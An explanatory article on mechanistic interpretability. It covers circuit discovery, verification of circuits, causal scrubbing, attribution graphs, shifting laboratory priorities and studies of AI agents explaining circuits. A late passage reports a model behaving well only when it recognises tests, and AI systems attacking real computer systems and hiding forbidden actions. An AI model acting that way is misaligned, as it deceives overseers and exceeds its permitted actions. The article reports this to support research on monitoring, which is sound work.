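| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

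Both circuits are perfectly faithful on every possible input, so testing more prompts can't help anyone choose between them. Both also pass the necessity test, because zeroing either one leaves a network that always outputs 0. Of the 64 possible subsets of the six components, 16 reproduce the network exactly, and five of those contain no smaller subset that also reproduces it.

This problem, where several answers fit the evidence, is called non-identifiability. It also occurs in trained networks small enough for researchers to check every subgraph. In a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR, several sets of neurons get all four inputs right, and many of these sets do not contain one another. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always leave a single answer, since two circuits can have the same number of edges but different connections. Tests with noisy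 inputs, or with inputs far outside the training range, separate some of the candidates but can rank them differently.

The same problem arises when researchers start from an algorithm and look for a part of the network that implements it. "Pass on $x_2$" and "compare the inputs, then undo the comparison" can both be found in the six-component network. Even a single circuit can have several descriptions. If a neuron is active only when both inputs are 0, one researcher may say that it detects "neither", while another may treat its inactive state as the signal and say that it detects "at least one". Those two descriptions differ only in wording, whereas the two circuits above differ in which components carry the answer.

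How much this matters depends on what the circuit is used for. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, take the pragmatic view that a circuit is worth having if it gives a short description of a behavior or lets someone predict or control it. By that standard, either circuit would do for someone who only wants a smaller network with the same output. The model itself can also contain several mechanisms for the same behavior, such as heads that back each other up, and the right account then includes all of them. But one faithful circuit is not enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the behavior relies on $x_1$, because the auditor would conclude "no" from the first circuit and "yes" from the second.

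### How hard the search is

One response is to look for a circuit with stronger properties, such as the smallest one, or for the components that every circuit needs. Adolfi and colleagues worked out how hard these are to find in multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as nodes. The table gives some of their results, first for circuits that only have to work on one known input, then for circuits that have to work on all possible inputs.

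| Request | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| The same, with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most $u$ neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most $k$ neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit (a necessary circuit) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
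| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Open |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case of it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but their answers are easy to check. For example, checking a circuit on one input only requires running it. Checking a circuit on all inputs requires ruling out a disagreement on any of them, which is why the first request falls in $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

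Finding the smallest sufficient circuit remains intractable even in shallow networks. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make the problem tractable either, whether the limit is a fixed number of extra neurons or a size ratio as close to 1 as the user likes.

These worst-case results rule out a fast program that answers such a request correctly for every network, but they don't show that any particular circuit, such as the one for IOI, is hard to find. The requests also require the circuit's output to match the model's exactly, while ACDC and its successors accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of allowing a close match to future work. They consider the results relevant to searches over a transformer's neurons because transformers contain MLP blocks, but a search over whole heads and blocks is a different problem.

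Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easy in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because search programs often return circuits that are unfaithful, unnecessarily large or inconsistent. This evidence is indirect, since noisy prompts or poor gradient estimates can cause the same faults even when the search is easy.

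Heuristics remain reasonable because a weaker but still useful kind of circuit is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues call it a quasi-minimal circuit (last row of the table). It must work and must contain at least one part whose removal breaks it. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if a program deletes components in a fixed order, at some point one more deletion must break the behavior. Binary search finds that point by halving the range with each test, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 components. However, the resulting circuit may be no smaller than the full network. On the six-component network, deleting $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ breaks the behavior, and so does deleting $v_1$ alone, so the search stops after two tests and returns the whole network, with $v_1$ as the essential part.

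Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the hard problems. This would explain why its circuits can work but still include many unnecessary edges.

Some questions about redundancy are also manageable. If a suspect group of parts is small, a researcher can remove each combination in turn and check whether the behavior survives. The eight backup name movers, for example, have only 256 combinations.

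### Guarantees for a whole region

Other proofs concern one circuit and one network. Hadad and colleagues use neural-network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a region. For example, if a model outputs $2a + 0.1b$, a circuit outputs only $2a$, and $b$ stays between 0 and 3 throughout the region, then their outputs never differ by more than 0.3. This bound holds for infinitely many inputs without running any of them. A verifier computes such bounds through all the layers and splits the region into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose.

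They define two guarantees. Let $f_G$ be the model's output, $f_C$ the circuit's, and $\delta$ the largest difference the user will accept.

- A circuit is **input-robust** if $|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta$ for every input $z$ in the region, with the ablated parts held at fixed values such as zero.
- A circuit is **patching-robust** if the same limit holds on the original inputs when the ablated parts take any values that inputs in the region can give them.

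To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full model, give both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. To prove the second, they give the model and the copy separate inputs and fill the copy's ablated parts with values from the model. They search for circuits greedily, as ACDC does, removing a component if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still meets the guarantee.

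Anani and colleagues use voting to get a different guarantee. It covers only which parts the search selects and does not limit how much the circuit's output can differ from the model's.

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks, one each for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (steering an aircraft on the ground). The parts were single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. Each circuit had to work on three images and on every image within a small distance of them. The baseline checked only the three images. The table gives average circuit sizes and times for input robustness.

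| Network | Parts | Baseline circuit | Baseline circuits that hold in the whole region | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The baseline took less than a second. For patching robustness, circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the guarantee in 33% to 63% of cases, and certified circuits of similar size took up to 90 minutes to find. The CIFAR-10 circuits in that test kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network.

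A baseline circuit fails if even one image in the region breaks the limit, so these failures don't mean that it does badly on typical images. The "100% robust" result for certified circuits doesn't guarantee that they choose the same class as the model. In the classification tasks, the limit applied only to the logit of the correct class, which could be off by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the other logits had no limit.

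Hadad and colleagues also tested a criterion on MNIST that required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, however far the logits moved. This criterion was easier to meet. The baseline circuits averaged only 5.2 neurons, yet 73% of them met it throughout the region, and the certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. Under the original criterion, enlarging the region by letting each pixel change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average certified circuit from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, almost the entire network.

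### What "minimal" can mean

A certified circuit may still contain useless parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality, which their six-component network illustrates.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
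| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | $\{v_1\}$ |

In the second row, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works. A greedy search that tests one part at a time can therefore get stuck before it finds the smaller circuit, even if it rechecks the remaining parts repeatedly.

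This can't happen if the test for a working circuit is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Suppose the greedy search finished with a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller working circuit $C'$, and let $c$ be a part of $C$ that $C'$ lacks. When the search tried removing $c$, the remaining parts included all of $C'$, so by monotonicity they formed a working circuit. The search would therefore have removed $c$, which contradicts the assumption that $c$ is in $C$. A single greedy pass therefore gives a subset-minimal circuit. The XOR example is not monotonic, because $\{v_1\}$ works and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ doesn't.

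Hadad and colleagues proved that requiring both kinds of robustness together makes the test monotonic under two conditions. The region for the patched values must include the region for the inputs, and any mixture of internal values from different inputs must be something that one input in the region can produce. The second condition is very demanding, and it would be risky to assume that an ordinary network meets it. In a layered network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so taking the first layer from one image and the second from another normally gives a combination that no image produces.

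Given monotonicity, it is also possible to search for the smallest working circuit of all. The search collects blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the full model. Every working circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set. If the blocking sets are $\{A\}$, $\{B, C\}$ and $\{C, D\}$, the smallest collection with a part from each is $\{A, C\}$, so no working circuit can have fewer than two parts. On MNIST, the search used blocking sets of up to three neurons, and some greedy circuits matched the resulting lower bound on size.

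None of these networks is a language model, and Hadad and colleagues note that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. Even if a verifier could handle GPT-2 Small, the number of queries would be another obstacle. One greedy pass over the model's 32,923 edges could take 17 days at the study's limit of 45 seconds of search per query.

### Proofs that depend on an explanation

In all this work, verification doesn't require knowing what a component does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used a human explanation to shorten a proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

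Gross and colleagues studied one model by hand and confirmed their account on the others. The head attends more to larger numbers, with attention growing about 3.4 times for each increase of 1, and then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 38, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38, so its logit is the highest.

They then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the model's weights, and they measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation.

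| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because a model with this architecture that gets certain simple sequences correct must also get the more complicated ones correct. The third proof goes further by grouping numbers that are well below the maximum and assuming the worst case for each group.

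A proof has to allow for the most harmful values that the unexplained parts of a model could take, which Gross and colleagues describe as a pessimal ablation. Mean ablation instead replaces those parts with average values. A poor explanation therefore leads to a weak theorem, not a false one. When they dropped a step that relies on some components barely varying, the third proof took about as long but guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy. The same proof strategy also tended to give better bounds for models whose attention more closely followed the simple "larger is better" pattern.

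The bound therefore depends on the explanation, unlike a faithfulness score. But it has to be judged together with the proof's length, because running the model on every input gives the best bound and requires no understanding of how the model works. The method also doesn't relieve experts of any work, since people found the mechanism and designed the 102 proof strategies, and the computer did the arithmetic. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs brought no qualitatively new insights into the models.

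Scaling these proofs to larger models will be difficult because they must allow for small errors accumulating. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They expect similar trouble in larger networks, where there may be no short explanation of why the errors don't accumulate. Estimating the typical error instead of the worst case might help, but it would give up the certainty of a proof.

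A certificate from Hadad and colleagues guarantees that the outputs of a circuit and its model agree within a stated tolerance over a stated region. The theorems from Gross and colleagues concern a model's accuracy on a stated set of inputs. Neither proves that a verbal description is true, even if the description helped someone find the proof. In the XOR network, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ would both be certified to agree exactly with the model on every input, although one passes $x_2$ on and the other reconstructs it from a comparison.

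## How experts check an explanation

To check an explanation, an expert works out what else should happen if it is right, then runs an experiment that could come out differently. Wang and colleagues thought that the name movers in the IOI circuit copy whatever name they attend to. If so, a head that attends more to a name should also push that name's logit higher. Across 500 sentences, the correlation between the two was above 0.81. The negative name movers should do the opposite. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of these heads' output, the attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

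These experiments each concern one class of heads. Other tests cover the whole circuit, or a whole explanation of it.

### Completeness and minimality

Besides faithfulness, Wang and colleagues set two criteria for the IOI circuit. A circuit is complete if it contains every node that the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones.

To test completeness, researchers remove the same group of parts $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $G$. If the circuit is complete, the two should suffer equally, so for every $K$ inside the circuit

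$$|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(G \setminus K)\,|$$

should be small, where $m$ is the average logit difference. Take heads A and B, which back each other up, and a circuit that contains only B. The circuit and the model both score 3, so the circuit looks perfect. Without B, the circuit falls to 0 while the model stays at 3 because A takes over, and the gap of 3 reveals that something is missing.

Minimality also has to allow for backups. If the circuit contains both heads, removing A alone changes nothing, yet A is not irrelevant. The test therefore asks whether there is *some* group $K$ whose removal makes the part $v$ matter, so that

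$$|\,m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)\,|$$

is large. With $K = \{B\}$, removing A lowers the score from 3 to 0, and A passes.

The heads in a 26-head circuit can form about 67 million groups, so researchers can test only some of them. The IOI circuit did much better on these tests than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest ones. The tests improve on the faithfulness score alone, which would not have shown the gap between the two circuits.

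Both tests, like the faithfulness score, concern localization, although the ablation depends on an idea about function. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a test of what the parts compute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to replace the ad hoc checks that each project had been inventing for itself. The idea is that if two inputs give a part the same information, swapping the part's activations between them should not affect performance. The test has four steps:

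1. Researchers write the hypothesis as a second, simpler graph. Its nodes are readable quantities, such as "the first number is above 3", and each one corresponds to a node in the model. Parts of the model with no counterpart are supposed not to matter.
2. For each matched node, they list which inputs are equivalent, meaning that the readable quantity has the same value on them.
3. A program works back from the output. Whenever it needs a matched node's activation, it picks a random equivalent input, then does the same for the nodes that feed that one. Parts that are supposed not to matter get their values from any random input.
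4. The program measures how much of the model's performance survives.

In an example adapted from the post, suppose a network receives two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, and must answer whether at least one is above 3. Part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and a third part combines the results. The inputs (5, 6) and (7, 0) are equivalent for A, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other.

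The table compares three hypotheses about this network. The right answer is "yes" for three quarters of the inputs, so an answer taken from a random input is correct 62.5% of the time. The last column rescales accuracy so that 62.5% becomes 0% and the intact network's accuracy becomes 100%.

| Hypothesis | Correct after scrubbing | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| A checks for a first number above 3, B for a second above 3 | 100% | 100% |
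| A checks for a first number above 5, B for a second above 3 | 83% | 56% |
| A checks for a first number above 3, B does not matter | 75% | 33% |

Under the second hypothesis, 4 and 1 are equivalent for A because neither is above 5. Swapping them changes A's actual value. Such swaps can cause a wrong answer only if the first number is at most 5 and the second at most 3, which is true of 3/8 of inputs. The answer is then wrong 4/9 of the time, so the overall error rate is 1/6. Under the third hypothesis, B's value comes from a random input, which causes errors on a quarter of all inputs.

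The first two hypotheses describe the same subgraph, so both would get a perfect score on a faithfulness test. Only the swaps show that one of them describes A wrongly.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the researchers, two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the string starts with an opening one. A third head checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. A hypothesis that included detail about how the first two heads get their information kept 88% of the performance. One with detail about the third head instead kept 84%, and one with both kept 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

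The second case was induction in a two-layer model. The standard account, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head, preserved only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, among other changes. Some of the changes allowed more information through, which tends to raise the score whether or not the account has improved. The 35% result is more informative because it shows that a widely accepted explanation left out a lot.

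A score like 72% is harder to interpret. The explanation could be mostly right but lack some details, or it could be seriously wrong. One of the method's developers wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The developer suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

Buck Shlegeris, also one of the developers, later called the negative results the project's main contribution and said those results had led the team to abandon interpretability. Shlegeris suspected that few others adopted the method because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that a published account of how small networks do modular arithmetic had done quite well when tested with the method. The method can also be slow, because the program visits a node once for every path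 from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave performance unchanged. Researchers can also make swaps that should change the model's answer, and predict what the new answer will be. They state an algorithm and match each of its variables to a part of the model. They then set a variable to the value it takes on another input, in both the algorithm and the model. If the explanation is correct, the two outputs should still agree. This test, called an interchange intervention, uses the same operation as patching in a value from another prompt, but researchers use the algorithm to predict the result.

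In the small network above, the answer for (2, 1) is "no". Suppose a researcher replaces A's activation with the one from (6, 0). In the algorithm, "the first number is above 3" switches from false to true, so the answer should become "yes". The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and for each variable.

A well-chosen pair of prompts can separate two explanations that both fit the model's ordinary behavior. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit might transmit the repeated name or its position. To test this, an expert can run the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and replace these heads' outputs with those from the same sentence beginning "When Mary and John". The repeated name is "Mary" in both sentences, but it first appears after "John" in one and before "John" in the other, so the replacement should change the model's prediction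 only if the heads transmit position.

If the heads transmit the name, the model should still avoid "Mary" and answer "John". If they transmit the position, it should now avoid the name that comes first and answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and reversing the position made the model prefer the wrong name.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post compared causal scrubbing with interchange interventions. Causal scrubbing makes all its swaps in a single run and never uses the output of the stated algorithm. Interchange interventions do use it, and early studies changed one variable at a time, though later ones allowed several. Predicting a particular new answer makes a success more convincing, because damage to the model would rarely produce exactly that answer.

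Neither method supplies the hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a review of the work behind interchange interventions, calls this a clear limitation. Researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is actually there.

### Which steps need judgment

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Propose what each part computes | Person |
| Choose the quantity that makes inputs equivalent | Person |
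| Sort the inputs, swap activations and calculate the score | Program |
| Think of rival explanations and build inputs that separate them | Person |
| Decide that the explanation is good enough | Person |

The step in the middle row is laborious, and a program does it better than a person could. Testing one hypothesis about the parenthesis model, for example, meant combining activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The steps in the other rows determine whether the result means anything. The researchers had no rule for when to stop revising the induction hypothesis, for instance, and stopped at 86%. Experts can also get these steps wrong, and researchers have since found errors in published head labels.

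Redwood Research lists several ways in which a false or incomplete hypothesis can get a good score.

- Two quantities may always go together in the data. If the first number in the example were only ever 1 or 6, "above 3" and "even" would make the same inputs equivalent, and both would score 100%.
- The hypothesis may omit parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Scrubbing then disrupts them and improves performance, which can hide the damage from another omission.
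- Scrubbing can remove harmful noise. If two parts add identical noise with a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Taking the two values from unrelated inputs reduces this to 2, so a hypothesis that ignores the connection can look better than the truth.

A hypothesis can also pass more simply, by being vague. A researcher could treat the whole network as one node labeled "the right answer". If the network is always right, this hypothesis keeps 100% of the performance but explains nothing. A score is therefore informative only if readers also know how detailed the hypothesis is.

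Some good hypotheses cannot be tested this way. The swaps require exactly equal values, so a part that tracks a continuous quantity may have no match to swap with. A hypothesis about a name that appears at three particular positions in a long text may apply to only one text in the dataset, leaving no other text to swap with.

Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever doing so changes the score most. This would reveal omissions such as the negative name movers. It would also automate part of the search for rival explanations, but someone would still have to build the adversary and decide which details it may add.

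### Attribution graphs

The examples so far involve small models or a few dozen heads. In a large model, a head or MLP block usually does many unrelated jobs, so no short description fits it. Researchers therefore build circuits from learned features, which tend to correspond to narrower concepts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did this in GPT-2 Small for bracket matching, induction and IOI. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its circuits, called attribution graphs, each describe how the model produced one token on one prompt.

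Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later layer. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLP blocks with the best transcoder left the top prediction unchanged on half of the test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

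An imitation that fails on half of the prompts is too crude to explain any one of them. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalization at their actual values. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, and the direct effects between features become linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

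$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes between them. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, so no patching is needed to see how much each source contributed.

A short prompt can still give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the program takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. With the results in a matrix $W$, the influence of every node on every other is

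$$B = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

where $W^2$ covers routes of two edges, $W^3$ routes of three, and so on. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behavior.

### From a pruned graph to a tested explanation

A program produces the pruned graph, which often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues interpret this graph by hand. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable. They then group features that play the same role on the prompt. They tried clustering programs for this step, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

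A graph of how Haiku completes "36+59=" suggested two main routes. One works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the other estimates the size of the sum. To test this, researchers reversed the sign of a group of features and observed how the other features changed. Reversing the features for the 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

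A separate last-digit route predicts this result, and 8 is also the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The test supports the existence of two routes, but not such a precise account of what happens inside one of them.

The broader checks gave mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. The graph's predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect, so a graph could pass these tests even if many of its details were wrong.

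The method gives satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, an online digest of Anthropic's interpretability papers. Published case studies come from these successes, so they overstate how well the method would work on a new prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several blind spots:

- **Attention.** The graph shows what information moves between positions, but not why the model moved it. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the whole point of induction.
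- **Errors.** No one can interpret the error nodes or trace them further back. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not explain the refusal.
- **Inactive features.** Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses them. A graph of active features leaves out the suppressed ones, even when their absence explains the answer.
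- **Features that are too narrow.** Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

Researchers have since worked on the first of these. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a GPT-2 project, uses separate transcoders for queries and keys, for values, and for MLP blocks, so that features also cover the attention computation.

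### Automating the labels

Labeling features is an obvious task to automate because a large model has millions of them, and experts make mistakes too. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature for "6 + 9" as one for sums ending in 5, because they had looked only at example texts. They caught such errors by plotting each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For most behaviors, researchers can't test every case this way.

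In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe individual MLP neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predict when the neurons fire. This replaces a reader's impression with a test that the description can fail. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a sympathetic critic, accepts that the descriptions are predictive but points out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on models with undisclosed architectures.

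A description can correctly predict when a neuron fires and still miss what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in prompts about two unrelated subjects, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. This omission matters in a circuit because the next component responds to the neuron's output.

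### What the laboratories now want

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. Conmy, first author on the ACDC paper, is a co-author. The team now chooses problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which have an objective result and track the real goal.

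Part of the reason is that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. The team also thinks its old measures of progress were misleading. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. Nanda and colleagues write that they never knew how to interpret a smaller but nonzero error. Causal scrubbing scores present a similar problem. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not.

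Their example of the new approach is an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple intervention had worked better than more complex methods. The researchers needed reasonable evidence of what one direction represents, but they did not need to find a circuit.

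Nanda and colleagues don't argue that ambitious work should stop. One commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who demand a route to impact in advance will miss them. Others answered that most progress comes in small steps. The two sides disagree about where to direct effort, and neither claims that anyone has fully explained a large model.

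Anthropic followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside models. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why, and Lindsey notes that the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove the decision.

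These investigations require an explanation of one decision rather than of a whole network. If an investigator concludes that a model broke a rule because it believed it was being tested, someone still has to rule out the other possible reasons.

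## Experiments in which AI agents explain the circuit

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a tool, reads the result and decides what to run next. With patching and attention maps as tools, an agent can try to explain a circuit as Wang, Variengien and colleagues did by hand for IOI. In two 2026 studies, researchers gave agents a finished circuit and asked them to explain its parts. The results are the most direct evidence so far on whether a program can replace the expert at this step.

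### An agent and six published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. They gave it 20 prompts and one part of a circuit at a time. It could use activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens, which applies the studied model's final output step to a single part's output to see which tokens that part promotes. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could also write its own prompts. Once it had explained every part, Claude grouped the parts by function.

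In one published run, an agent studied a name mover head in the IOI circuit. Its first hypotheses included that the head picks out the recipient after verbs of giving, that it finds the person who is not acting, and that it simply favors names in certain positions. The agent then tried sentences with "talked to" instead of "gave", with the names in the other order, and with three people. These were sensible experiments, and the agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name.

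In the published account, though, the S-inhibition heads determine which name is selected, and the name mover copies whichever name it attends to. The agent studied each head separately, so it attributed the selection to the name mover. It also concluded that the name mover carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, which conflicts with the results of the copying test by Wang, Variengien and colleagues.

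The six circuits covered Greater-Than, three-letter acronyms, the colors of objects, which object is in which box, and IOI in two models. They ranged from 8 to 64 heads. GPT-5 scored each explanation by matching it to one of between two and seven published descriptions from the same circuit, so a partly wrong explanation could still count as correct if the right description was the closest.

Across all its runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each part it analyzed. Haklay and colleagues call the scores competitive with the experts' analyses, though the agent usually fell short of a perfect match. But a much simpler one-shot baseline did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed batch of results, including patches from randomly chosen prompts, and asked for an explanation in a single answer.

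Either the agent's extra experiments didn't improve its explanations, or the scoring was too coarse to detect the improvement. Only the agent could run a test designed to refute its own first idea, but the score was based on the final answer, so a lucky guess that matched the published description could score as well as an explanation that had survived such a test.

### Mistakes in the answer key

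Some disagreements were the experts' fault. In the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labeled one head a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may fit IOI sentences better, but it is doubtful as a general description of the head.

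They found a larger problem in LLaMA-7B, where researchers had described 40 heads as "value fetchers" that retrieve the object in the box the prompt asks about. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object at least half the time. One head did so on 17% of prompts, and on 66% its output promoted a wrong object most strongly. Other heads fitted the label well, including one that attended most to the correct object on 90% of prompts and never promoted a wrong object most strongly.

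Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt noticeably raised the right object's probability on only 3% to 18% of prompts, depending on the head. So these heads rarely lower that probability by much. The label may still be reasonable for the group as a whole, but an agent that correctly reported what many of the individual heads do would lose marks.

### Answers that the model already knew

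The IOI circuit is so well known that a language model could have learned about it in training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the circuit without running experiments or searching the web. It listed heads by number for five of the circuit's classes, including all 16 published members of those classes. Its only errors were two extra heads in the duplicate-token class. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory, though less accurately.

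This would have been easy to miss, because while analyzing the heads, Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used its own terms, and made mistakes in its explanations. One answer from the one-shot system did use the phrase "name mover". For the box task, Claude denied knowing the circuit but still described a procedure broadly like the published one. A model can guess well here because researchers have documented only a few kinds of mechanism, and the prompts make some of them obvious.

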